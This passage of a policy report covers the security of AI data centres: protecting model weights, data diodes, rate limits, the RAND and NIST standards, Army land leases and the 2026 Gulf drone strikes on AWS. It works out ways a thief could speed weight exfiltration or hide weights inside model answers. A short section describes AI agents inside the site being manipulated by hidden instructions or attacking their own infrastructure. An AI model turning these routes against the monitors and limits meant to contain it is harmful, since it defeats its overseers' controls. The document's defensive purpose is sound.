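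A sealed module that holds only keys is practical now, but one that contains the entire calculation is still a design problem because of its scale. A key is a few dozen bytes, and a processor that uses a few watts can handle it. A large model may need a whole rack that draws more than 100 kilowatts, with power and coolant passing through the seal. Operators would also need more spares, because technicians could not open the module to replace a failed chip without first destroying or removing the secrets.

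These protections do not prevent a customer from asking a model many questions and training another model on the answers. The imitation may be good enough to sell, and making it requires no access to the weights. The programme's work on adversarial machine learning covers this kind of extraction. The main defences are limits on use and monitoring for suspicious patterns of questions.

### Controlling what crosses the boundary

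A cross-domain solution is a device, or a set of devices, that strictly controls what may pass between networks of different trust. Armed forces use them to move data between secret and less secret systems. An ordinary firewall inspects each message and either forwards or blocks it. A cross-domain solution typically extracts the content of the message, converts it to a simple format with fixed rules, checks it against those rules, and builds a new message on the other side. This should remove malicious code hidden in the original message's structure.

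Some of these systems contain a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at the sending end and a light detector at the receiving end. No software fault can reverse the flow, because the receiving end has no light source. But the receiver also cannot confirm receipt or request missing data, so the sender has to add error-correcting data or send everything more than once.

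A data diode that points inward would let an operator send software updates to a protected network while letting nothing out. That suits an archive, but a model that serves people has to return answers, so it needs a second path that points outward, and a thief could try to steal the weights through it. The diodes still help because each direction has its own narrow route with its own checks, and an outside intruder cannot have the two-way exchange with an inner machine that most hacking requires.

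These devices are mature for military messages and sensor readings, which have predictable formats. Answers from an AI model are harder to check because they can contain free text, images or computer code, and a simple set of rules cannot establish that a paragraph is harmless. Existing products also tend to be specialised and expensive, a problem the call alludes to with the phrase "commodity cross-domain solutions". Users may have to wait for checks and may be unable to send some types of file.

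### How long it would take to copy a model

An outward path can have a speed limit, like the one in the draft SL5 standard, as well as a content check. The time to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the line in bits per second. A model with one trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, occupies 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

| Speed of the line | Time to send 1 terabyte |
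|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

The last figure assumes that the thief can use the whole line. If real answers take up nine tenths of it, the theft takes about two and a half years. The limit has to be in hardware that nobody can adjust over the network, or an intruder would raise it.

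Ninety-three days is less reassuring given that RAND, in its grades of attacker, allowed a year for a standard state operation and several years for a top-priority one. A cap gives somebody time to notice the theft, so it is of little use if nobody is looking.

The calculation also omits several ways an attacker could copy the model faster. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight would halve the time to 46 days, usually with only a modest loss of quality. If the secret model is an altered version of a public one, the attacker may need to copy only the differences. An attacker who controls ten separately capped lines could send a tenth of the model through each and finish in nine days.

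A thief could also bypass the main connection. A technician could carry a terabyte out in a pocket, on a drive the size of a thumb. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, also identifies the management network and covert channels as possible routes, so a cap on the main connection would leave gaps. Some copies may be outside the data centre. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, although the speaker expected the practice to decline.

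A tight cap on outgoing data can protect a model with thousands of users, but probably not one with hundreds of millions. If a million people are receiving answers at once, at about 200 bytes of text a second each, the site has to send 1.6 gigabits a second. At that rate, a thief could copy out the whole model in 83 minutes, or in under six days using only 1% of the traffic.

The operator of a busy site would need to check that the outgoing data is the model's answers. It could do this by repeating a sample of the calculations on a separate machine and comparing the results. A thief would then have to hide the weights inside plausible answers, for instance through small choices of wording. At one hidden bit per token, the theft would take about eight years over a one-megabit-per-second line full of text. Repeating the calculations takes extra computing power, and differences in rounding between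 chips can prevent genuine answers from matching exactly.

### Watching the links between chips

The links inside a cluster are built to move as much data as possible. An Nvidia H100 can send around 450 gigabytes a second to its neighbours, so a one-terabyte model could pass from one chip to another in just over two seconds. An intruder who controls one server might use these links to reach others, which security specialists call lateral movement, or to collect the pieces of a model on a server that can send data outside the cluster. Ordinary security products mostly monitor the slower networks that connect servers to offices and the internet.

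Inspecting the full contents of the traffic at such speeds would be very expensive. A monitor can more easily record which machines communicate, how much they send and when. Training produces regular traffic because the chips exchange similar amounts of data at every step, so a sudden transfer to an unfamiliar machine should stand out. Serving produces less regular traffic because users' requests vary, and operators would soon ignore a monitor that raised the alarm at every unusual request.

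*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, by MIRI, an American research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, considers devices that intercept traffic between racks, or between the hardware and outside users. MIRI mainly wants to check whether a data centre obeys rules on AI, but the same devices could help to find a thief. They are hard to combine with the encrypted links between chips that Thiergart and colleagues want in their SL5 standard, because encryption stops a monitor as well as an intruder from reading the traffic. A monitor with the keys could read it, but would become another target for intruders.

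Monitoring is probably the least mature of these protections. It also cannot stop a theft unless a person or an automatic control cuts the connection in time, and no human operator could do so on a link that transfers a model in two seconds.

### A design for serving a model at SL5

In 2024 RAND thought that serving customers at SL5 would need more research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a way to do it for a limited group of users. The design combines several of the measures above in a site used only to run trained models.

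RAND divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them through one-way data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols for messages between them. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design does what its specification requires. The work grows quickly with the complexity of the design, so RAND wants components with the fewest possible features, built for this one purpose from the initial concept down to the circuits. The proof covers only what the specification describes, so it will not reveal a radio signal leaking from a cable if the specification omits radio signals.

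RAND accepts that the design would not suit most users, because connections are limited, software is fixed and few people are allowed in. It recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A fixed system is easier to verify, but its operator cannot quickly install a better model or repair a newly discovered flaw. Restricted entry could also slow repairs, so emergency services that need answers during a crisis would presumably want a second site.

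RAND says that these centres can be built today with proven technologies, but it recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes. Both can be true if the parts exist but nobody has yet combined them. Many security failures arise when parts are combined, so a prototype that survived attacks by skilled testers would be far better evidence than the design alone. The centres also protect a model only after training, so a spy can steal the weights from the training site if its security is weaker.

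*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation by Comer and Young (2026), gives some idea of how hard it is to derive the requirements. It applied STPA, a method that safety engineers developed for complex machinery, to an AI data centre under attack by a state. STPA starts from the losses that designers want to prevent and works back to the controls that would prevent them. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young reported that the method helped settle disputes about security by putting users' needs in context, but that accurate results required specialists in each subject and an experienced facilitator.

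### AI agents inside the site

All these protections assume that the defender can trust the software it has approved. AI agents weaken that assumption. An agent that repairs servers or writes code for a data centre needs passwords, internal tools and sometimes permission to change settings. Someone might manipulate it with instructions hidden in a document, or it might pursue its task in a harmful way that nobody intended. In both cases the agent already has access to internal systems, and attestation would not reveal the problem because it would correctly show that an approved program was running.

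Participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission systems for agents third for importance. They ranked research on "AI self-attacks", in which a model attacks the infrastructure that runs it, fifth for value for money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Britain's NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond to incidents that involve agents, because such incidents could develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

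Much of the defence against a corrupt employee also works against an agent. The operator can give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its current task requires, record what it does, and require a person to approve changes to the security system. Diodes and hardware speed limits restrict an agent as they do a person. But operators install agents to avoid waiting for people, so every required approval removes some of the benefit, and operators will face pressure to drop the approvals that seem to cause the most delay.

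### Cryptography that can be replaced

Secure boot, attestation, confidential computing and control over copies all rely on cryptography, and in December 2026 some of it turned out to be weaker than experts had thought. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had confirmed that a new discovery was valid and affected algorithms now in use. The agency's chief technology officer would not identify the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the discovery affects the signatures and keys in AI data centres.

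The discovery is separate from a theoretical attack, published by Anthropic a few days earlier, on the "post-quantum" algorithms meant to withstand future quantum computers. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the NCSC did not consider that attack a threat to the new algorithms and told organisations to keep to their existing timetables for adopting them. After the American warning about algorithms in current use, the NCSC called for urgent action on moving to the post-quantum ones.

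Data centres can usually switch software to a new algorithm with an update, but the first program in secure boot is fixed in the chip. If that program accepts only one kind of signature and attackers learn to forge that kind, they could sign malicious firmware that the chip would accept for the rest of its life. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring two signatures of different kinds, so that an attacker has to break both, or by building in a post-quantum algorithm. They have to make either choice before the chip goes into production.

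A thief who copies encrypted weights today can keep them until somebody breaks the encryption, and changing the algorithm later does not protect the copy already taken. The loss is smaller if the model is obsolete by then.

The ability to replace cryptography creates its own security risk, because an attacker may try to misuse the update process to install something weaker. RAND's fixed software avoids much of that risk but makes a broken algorithm harder to remove. A reasonable compromise would be to allow cryptographic updates only from inside the building and with the approval of several people. Data diodes and hardware speed limits would keep working until a broken algorithm was replaced, because neither depends on cryptography.

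## United States standards and site conditions for secure AI data centres

American officials have been trying to settle which of these protections an AI data centre should have since President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025. The order required the defence and energy departments to lease federal sites to companies that would build large AI data centres. In return, the companies had to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which also covered any model weights kept on the site.

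President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before anyone could have built a data centre under it. The replacement order mainly aimed to speed up permits. It kept the idea of leasing military land but dropped the detailed security terms.

On the same day, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. These centres would serve the armed forces and intelligence agencies and would have to withstand attacks by the most capable states. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* cites this call as background to the institute's own work. But NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems agree, so its draft standard addresses ordinary federal and commercial sites. Any standard for the military and intelligence centres may be secret.

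### What NIST took from supercomputers

NIST published the draft, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026. Guo and Tomlinson start from the institute's earlier guidance on supercomputers, which scientists use to run large simulations, and take the four zones from it. They then look for places where AI data centres differ too much for the older advice to fit.

The access zone differs most between a supercomputer and an AI data centre. A supercomputer mainly admits researchers who have accounts and submit jobs. An AI data centre may also answer requests from the public, fetch documents from customers' systems and exchange data with outside programs, which gives attackers more opportunities to attack. In the computing zone, several customers may share one chip, and the software comes from many sources and changes quickly. The management zone therefore has to log and check much more activity.

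A supercomputer is a good template for a training site because a simulation, like a training run, is one very large job. It is less useful for a site that serves models to the public, which is probably why so much of the draft's new material is about the gateway.

### Fourteen threats and six recommendations

Guo and Tomlinson group the dangers into 14 categories. Some are familiar from ordinary cloud computing, such as a customer's program breaking out of its virtual machine and reaching the host computer. Others are more specific to AI. For example, if a chip's memory is not cleared when one customer's job ends, the next customer may be able to read what remains. Developers also depend on free software and models from strangers. In December 2022, attackers used a malicious package called torchtriton to target people who installed PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models.

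When training is spread across several sites, attackers can also intercept traffic on the links between them. Microsoft already connects distant data centres with dedicated optical fibre for this kind of training. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders because they act on their own inside the system.

The draft is still rough in places. For example, it states that the average time between the publication of a software flaw and its first known use by attackers has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018, but gives no unit.

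Its six recommendations are broad:

- Strengthen the gateway, log questions and answers, and screen questions for attempts to copy the model.
- Monitor the whole site and keep records that auditors can use.
- Check every user, device and program at every request, even inside the network, and use secure boot and confidential computing.
- Require a person to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.
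- Design training so that it survives hardware failures. If a machine fails, the others can redo only the part of the calculation that it lost, instead of going back to the last checkpoint.
- Build security and testing into the site from the start.

Confidential computing can conflict with logging at the gateway, because it hides customers' data from the operator while the logs give somebody a readable record of it. The operator could keep the logs inside the protected environment, or the AI developer could hold them, but the draft does not specify who should. Whoever holds the logs will have a collection of customers' secrets that could attract attackers.

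A larger weakness is that no site could fail an audit against Guo and Tomlinson's draft. It has no security levels, does not specify which grade of attacker a site should be able to stop, and often describes measures without requiring them. For example, the draft SL5 standard requires a hardware speed limit on outgoing data, but Guo and Tomlinson say only that gateways at some high-security sites "can be rate-limited".

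The draft also leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the operational technology, the supply chain and staff, which a related project will cover. The draft still lists suppliers and insiders among the threats, so it describes some dangers without giving the main defences against them. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centre security lacks established standards and best practices, and they present the draft as groundwork for later guidelines.

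*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that the draft calls security a shared responsibility of operators, customers and model owners but assigns more of the work to operators. That is reasonable for firmware and network monitoring but less so for access to model weights, because a cloud provider cannot decide which of an AI developer's engineers may handle them.

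NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026. Wiley Rein urged companies to use their comments to ask for flexibility in their duties, so the final version could be even less specific. The supercomputer guidance took about a year from first draft to final version, and at that pace this guidance would be ready in mid-2027.

### Where existing standards fall short

Five months before the NIST draft, *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examined whether companies could use existing standards for a site with one owner and one user that trains leading models. It concludes that the common standards work well in the settings they were written for, but that those settings do not include AI training.

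The standards have different limits. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 lists results that any organisation should aim for, but doesn't specify how to achieve them. NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, is far more detailed but was written for conventional computer systems. SP 800-171 covers the confidentiality of sensitive government information held by contractors, so sabotage of a training run is largely outside its purpose. The AI Risk Management Framework is mostly about how AI systems behave and affect people. Under ISO 27001 and SOC 2 (an audit of a service company's controls), the company chooses which systems the auditor examines and may leave out the training cluster. The foundation also reviewed the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

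It found six main gaps across these standards, and proposed measures to use until a dedicated standard exists:

| Gap | Why it matters in AI training | Interim proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic inside the cluster | Most data moves between chips, where the usual inspection points do not exist | Record which controls do not fit and what will replace them |
| Management systems | An intruder in one controller can spread through the cluster | Isolate the management network and treat it as the most sensitive on site |
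| Hardware and firmware | There are more parts to trust, and too few suppliers for buyers to bargain with | Vet firmware suppliers and set rules for updates |
| Checkpoints | Each is a portable copy of the model | Put strict access and integrity controls on checkpoint storage |
| Detection and response | Monitoring tools cannot keep up, and pausing a run to investigate wastes computing time | Agree on definitions of AI incidents and prepare a plan for each |
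| Physical attack and stray signals | Few standards outside classified work require enough shielding | None specific to this gap |

The lack of an interim proposal for shielding is understandable, given how hard it is to shield a finished hall.

The foundation wants the eventual standard to be an overlay on an existing catalogue of controls, like the draft SL5 standard. It would start from NIST's "high-impact" controls, which are for systems whose failure would be severe or catastrophic. NIST also seems to be planning an overlay, but its overlay for supercomputers starts from the "moderate" set. If NIST reuses that overlay for AI, the baseline will be lower than the foundation wants. The high-impact set seems the better choice for a leading model that a hostile state might steal.

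NIST has other work under way that could fill some of the gaps. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft of a "Cyber AI Profile", which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI (NIST, 2025), and it is also preparing overlays for AI systems in general. The foundation proposes extending both to the chips and networks of large clusters. The foundation's own analysis also needs extending, because it excludes sites that serve models and sites with several owners. It therefore does not cover Stargate Abilene, which serves models and has several owners.

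### What the Army asks for in return for land

The government can still impose conditions on data centres built on federal land, though the conditions have changed. The Army asked industry for ideas and received 200 proposals, according to *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026). It has planned data centres at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and in late November 2026 it was offering land at nine installations.

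The main published condition is that developers must be able to keep the host base powered for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). Federal News Network's *Army offers its land to private companies for power plants, data centers* (2026) likewise reports that the Army wants energy resilience in return for the land.

This condition is demanding. A base that draws 30 MW, for example, would use about 10,000 megawatt-hours in 14 days. Batteries on that scale would be extremely expensive, so a developer will probably need its own power station or a large store of fuel. The condition protects the base but not necessarily the data centre, because in a long power cut a developer could shut down its chips and send the electricity to the base. It also does not prevent model theft. A base's fences and guards help against intruders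 on foot, but most of RAND's 38 routes to a model's weights do not involve physically breaking into the site.

### The dispute over foreign components

Some members of Congress want a stricter condition on the equipment. Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, added a measure to the House version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. It would bar companies that lease land from the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) from installing or operating data centre equipment containing certain circuit boards, advanced semiconductors or other parts that the department considers a security risk because of where they were made.

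Mills said the aim was to keep Chinese components off military bases. Quesada (2026), in *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components*, quotes support from the Printed Circuit Board Association of America, whose members would gain business from the rule. From 1 January 2027, the U.S. Code's *Additional requirements pertaining to printed circuit boards* bars the department from buying certain circuit boards from specified countries, but a private tenant on a base could still install the same boards. The measure would close that gap.

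The Army objected in June, when a senior official told reporters that American industry did not yet make some of the necessary components, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026). By late July, the Army was warning that the measure put more than $1.3 billion of planned private investment at risk, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026).

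That figure comes from the Army, which wants the projects to go ahead. It is also small by industry standards. At Abilene's cost per megawatt, $1.3 billion would pay for about 34 MW of computing equipment, or a third of one of the eight buildings there. The Army's stronger argument is that the parts are not available, because a developer cannot comply by spending more if nobody makes an acceptable board.

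The White House took a milder position than the Army. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) "opposes" or "strongly opposes" many other sections of the bill, but on this one it supports moving supply chains to the United States and asks to work with Congress so that "immediate and broad restrictions" do not deter investors. That leaves room for a compromise, such as a separate deadline for each type of component, based on when approved suppliers can deliver it.

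The measure would reduce the risk that a foreign state could use suspect equipment on a base to monitor or disrupt military activity nearby, wherever the AI models are. Its benefit for the security of the models is less certain. An American-made board can still run flawed firmware, and a developer that finds the rule too strict can build on private land with the same foreign parts and without the Army's guards.

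Other proposals would have Congress examine each project instead of restricting its parts. Garamendi's *Amendment to H.R. 8800* would require the department to certify details of each data centre agreement to Congress at least 90 days before signing it. The House Armed Services Committee rejected Democratic amendments on data centres, apparently including this one, before approving the bill 44 to 12 (E&E News, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). A separate defence spending bill, which the House Appropriations Committee approved in June, also calls for scrutiny of data centres on bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

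The House passed the defence bill, which included the component measure, by 216 votes to 212 in July. E&E News' *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* attributes the narrow margin mainly to Democratic concern about war spending, so the vote is a poor measure of support for the component measure itself. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version of the bill by October.

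On 8 December, both chambers released new texts of the bill. Smith (2026) calls the House text final in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, while Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that differences remained. The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the President's signature. The component measure will bind the Army's tenants only if the enacted version includes it.

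### Whether buyers and insurers can make a standard stick

NIST's final standard will be voluntary for private companies. Some people think a voluntary standard is enough because customers and insurers will insist on it anyway. There is good precedent for customers doing so. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that federal contractors already have to apply SP 800-53 under procurement rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Many private customers also ask data centres for certificates. A large buyer can act faster than a legislature and can refuse to renew a contract if the supplier falls short.

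Buyers mostly insist on security that protects them. A bank wants its data kept private and its service kept running, and it will pay for both. If a thief copies the model the bank uses, the bank's service carries on, and the harm falls on whoever the thief attacks with the copy. A federal agency has wider interests than a bank, but its contract may cover only the servers that answer its requests, even if the developer trained the model at another site with weaker security.

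Insurers set prices from past claims, but no confirmed theft of model weights had become public by December 2025, so they have almost no data for pricing this risk. A policy would normally cover the developer's losses and legal liabilities, which could be far smaller than the damage to the public. Insurers are also wary of state attackers, who are the main concern at the higher security levels. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks. A covert theft might not fall under that exclusion, but an insurer would struggle to price it. Insurance seems better suited to fires, power cuts and ordinary crime, where claims are frequent enough to show which precautions work.

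Even a willing buyer or insurer could do little with the present draft, because a contract needs terms that an auditor can check, such as who may open the checkpoint store or how fast data may leave the site. The foundation found that developers and operators currently either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or invent their own controls. Buyers therefore have no common measure for comparing suppliers. A voluntary standard with clear tests would help them compare, and would probably improve reliability and the protection of customers' data. It is unlikely to produce defences against a determined state, because those cost the most and benefit customers little.

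The government could require more without a new law by writing a finished standard into its leases and contracts. A lease can cover the building and every machine in it, but it affects only developers who want the Army's land enough to accept the terms. Contracts would reach more companies, but to protect a model's weights they would have to cover the site where the developer trains the model as well as the servers the contracting agency uses.

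## Physical attack, building controls, staff and suppliers

An attacker can do serious harm through a data centre's building, controls, staff or suppliers without touching the AI software, but NIST has left all four to a later project. A physical attack is the use of force against a site or the lines that feed it. An attack on operational technology tampers with the controls that run the power, cooling and doors. An insider is anyone with permission to enter the building or use its network, including contractors and guards. Suppliers and investors can gain influence over a site before it opens by selling it equipment or owning a share of it.

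### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone damaged an AWS site in Bahrain when it struck nearby. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

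AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones, so that one zone can take over from another. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, according to Fortune (2026). They are far enough apart for a fire or a local power cut to affect only one, but a military campaign can easily reach them all.

According to AWS's status log (AWS, 2026), this arrangement worked at first. On the afternoon of 1 March, "objects" struck a data centre in one UAE zone and started a fire. The fire service cut the power to the building and its generators, so the backup supply could not take over. Programs that customers had spread across several zones kept running, as did Amazon's storage service, S3, which is designed to survive the loss of one zone.

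About 17 hours later, a second UAE zone lost power. S3 began to fail at a high rate, and so did DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs already running in the third zone mostly kept going, but nobody could start new ones anywhere in the region. The log also lists disruption to Bedrock, which customers use to access AI models. Fortune (2026) reported outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software.

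The two zones were lost 17 hours apart, according to the log, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the losses as simultaneous. Customers could have used that time to copy their data out of the country. In its first updates, however, AWS directed them to the neighbouring zones, which is good advice after an ordinary fire but not in a war.

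| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Two of three zones lose power | One zone loses power |
| April | AWS says the region cannot reliably support customers and that repairs will take several months | A second zone fails and the whole region goes offline |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in one zone and keeps working on the other two | AWS gives up on all data held only in this region |

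AWS first expected recovery to take hours, then at least a day, then months. Its log still listed both regions as disrupted in November.

In Bahrain, customers had trouble moving between zones even when only one was damaged. The software company Kong tried on 2 March to move its service to the other Bahrain zones, but critical AWS services there were not responding (Kong, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026). In *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, Pattanaik (2026) reported another strike at the start of April, which probably explains the loss of a second zone. The database company MongoDB then warned customers, in *Impaired Cluster Operations*, that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain.

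The Revolutionary Guards claimed in July to have destroyed the AWS site in Bahrain with missiles. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on the AWS status page, but the region was already offline, so a further strike might not have shown up there.

In *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, Markovic (2026) reports that, according to AWS, most customers had moved before the losses became permanent. The customers who permanently lost data had no usable copy outside the damaged area, although a remote backup is one of the cheapest precautions in computing.

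### What operators and governments changed

AWS urged customers to leave both regions, suspended some billing and began replacing the damaged equipment. Banks also faced a legal problem in leaving, because Gulf states usually require them to keep customer data in the country. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the UAE's central bank issued short-term permissions to use foreign data centres. The news came on 10 March, nine days after the first strike. Regulators could agree such exceptions in advance so that banks could move their data within hours.

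The UAE is also reconsidering its largest AI project, a 5 GW campus planned for a single 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. Officials will now probably spread most of it across the country, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, stays where it is, near an air base that hosts American troops. Iran's armed forces published a video in April that purported to show the cluster's location.

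The sources described plans for missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling. Some buildings may go underground, and those with the most sensitive data may go inside mountains, but the plans are not final. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. OpenAI had expected to take a fifth of the campus but had not signed a lease as of September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war may not be the only reason OpenAI had not signed.

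The American response addresses drone threats in general, not specifically those to data centres. In November 2026 the Department of Transportation set up a process for federal agencies to assess and deploy equipment that detects, tracks or disables drones. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) says the initiative does not identify any new or imminent threat.

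The Federal Aviation Administration has also proposed letting operators of critical sites apply for no-fly zones for drones, as sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) explains. Congress asked for such a system in 2016, before the Gulf strikes. Each zone would generally reach up to 400 feet and stay within the owner's property, and the site would have to be able to receive the identification signals that legally operated drones broadcast. A zone would help guards tell a hobbyist from a spy, but it is a legal boundary and would not stop an armed drone, which at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. American law generally bars private companies from jamming drones or shooting them down, so a data centre under attack would depend on the government.

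Most physical security guidance assumes an intruder on the ground. Official British guidance recommends layers of protection, with cameras and alarms to detect the intruder and fences, walls and locked doors to slow the intruder down until guards or police arrive. The important figure is the delay after the alarm. If the barriers take eight minutes to get through and the police take fifteen to arrive, the intruder has seven minutes inside. This approach suits burglars and saboteurs on foot, but a drone can fly over the barriers, so the site needs either air defence or the ability to tolerate the damage.

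### Hardening one site or spreading the work

Hardening means making one site more difficult to damage. It suits work that has to stay in one place, such as training a model on tens of thousands of closely linked chips or processing military data that the government will not send abroad. It also limits the number of places that hold the model weights.

Concrete over the chips does not protect the grid connection or the outdoor cooling equipment, which even a buried hall needs to get rid of its heat. In the Gulf, much of the harm was indirect. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, and the drone in Bahrain did not hit the building. Interceptors can also run out during a long attack. Hardening is therefore more useful against a few weapons than against an enemy who can keep firing for months.

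Dispersal means spreading work over several sites so that some of them survive. The cost depends on the number of sites and how many of them the operator wants to be able to lose. If *k* of *n* equal sites fail, the rest can carry the full load only if the operator has bought *n*/(*n* − *k*) times the capacity it normally needs.

| Number of sites | Losses to withstand | Capacity to buy |
|---|---|---|
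| 3 | 1 | 1.5 times normal need |
| 3 | 2 | 3 times normal need |
| 10 | 2 | 1.25 times normal need |

Ordinary cloud services often compromise by using a group of three zones that can survive the loss of one. This is expensive for AI, since 50% more capacity would cost $15.6 billion at Abilene's prices. An operator could instead plan to rent spare chips elsewhere, but capacity for running AI models is already scarce, according to the head of an AWS partner company quoted by Haranas. In the UAE, AWS warned after the first strike that customers might wait longer than usual for servers in the undamaged zones.

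Dispersal fails when one enemy can reach every site, as happened in the Gulf, or when the surviving sites depend on software that ran at the lost ones. The law may also forbid a move to another site. Simonovich and Beato, in *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*, add that the delay in sending data over long distances can make such a move impractical.

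Any developer should keep encrypted copies of its weights and recent checkpoints in another country, or at least far outside the same enemy's reach, and hold the keys somewhere else, since storing copies is cheap. Spare chips are expensive, so it makes sense to pay for them only for services that people cannot do without. A large training run can reasonably stay on one moderately hardened site, because if the site were destroyed, a developer with a remote checkpoint would lose time and equipment but keep the model.

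The UAE's mix of both approaches is sensible, but spreading a campus across one small country protects it mainly against a few accurate strikes. Iran has already hit targets in several Gulf states. A second site in Europe would be safer from Iran, though it would not satisfy a government that wants to control its own compute.

### How building controls can stop the chips

An attacker can shut down a hall of chips without explosives by stopping its cooling. If a rack draws 120 kilowatts and has 100 litres of water in its share of the cooling loop, the water warms by 30°C in under two minutes once the loop stops shedding heat. Chips normally slow down and then switch themselves off before they burn, so the likely result is an outage rather than ruined hardware. But even perfectly secure servers are useless until the cooling works again. The cold weather at Abilene had that effect for days.

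An attacker with access to the power controls can do the same more abruptly, by opening a switch or preventing the backup supply from taking over. One with access to the door controls might let an accomplice in or keep engineers out during a repair.

In October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, forcing the shops to throw food away, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). This is the nearest recent parallel to an attack on a data centre's cooling controls. It shows that attackers are willing to target such controls, but gives little idea of how often they would succeed against an AI site, because data centres have better-funded engineers than supermarkets.

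The first standard defence is to keep building controls on a separate network from office computers and customers' programs, with only a few monitored connections between them. A one-way device can send temperature readings out without letting commands in. Simonovich and Beato recommend using firewalls, closing unused connections and reviewing these settings regularly, since security tends to erode over time. They also want operators to monitor power, backup, cooling and door systems together, because a pattern across several systems may reveal an attack that looks like a minor fault in each. Simonovich works for Siemens Energy, which sells industrial security, but the advice is conventional.

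Contractors' remote connections are harder to secure. An operator can keep each connection switched off by default, open it only for a particular job, give each engineer a personal account and record what the engineer does. These controls slow repairs. If a chiller fails at three in the morning, the data hall may overheat and shut down before the site finds someone to approve the connection. The best compromise is probably a short list of people on duty who can grant access at any hour.

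The last defence is manual fallback, in which staff run the essential equipment by hand when they no longer trust its computers. They need local switches and valves, safety cut-outs that work without the network, and clean copies of the controllers' settings stored offline. They also need to practise, because a modern site has many pumps and valves but few people, and an untested plan to operate them by hand may not work. Simonovich and Beato suggest regularly scheduling periods on backup power, mainly so that operators learn how their systems and the grid interact. These exercises could also test whether staff can manage without automatic controls.

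NPSA tells operators to assume that some cyber-attack will succeed, which makes fallback more than an optional extra for whichever company runs the building.

### Insiders and the limits of vetting

The case of Linwei Ding shows why RAND was concerned about insiders. Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Prosecutors said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to hide that Ding was in China. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before starting to copy the files, so a background check at hiring could easily have found nothing.

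Vetting is the investigation of a person before, and sometimes during, employment. An ordinary check covers identity, the right to work, previous jobs and criminal record. Government vetting for secret work can go much further, into debts, foreign contacts and private life. The law is one reason why private checks may fall short of what SL5 needs:

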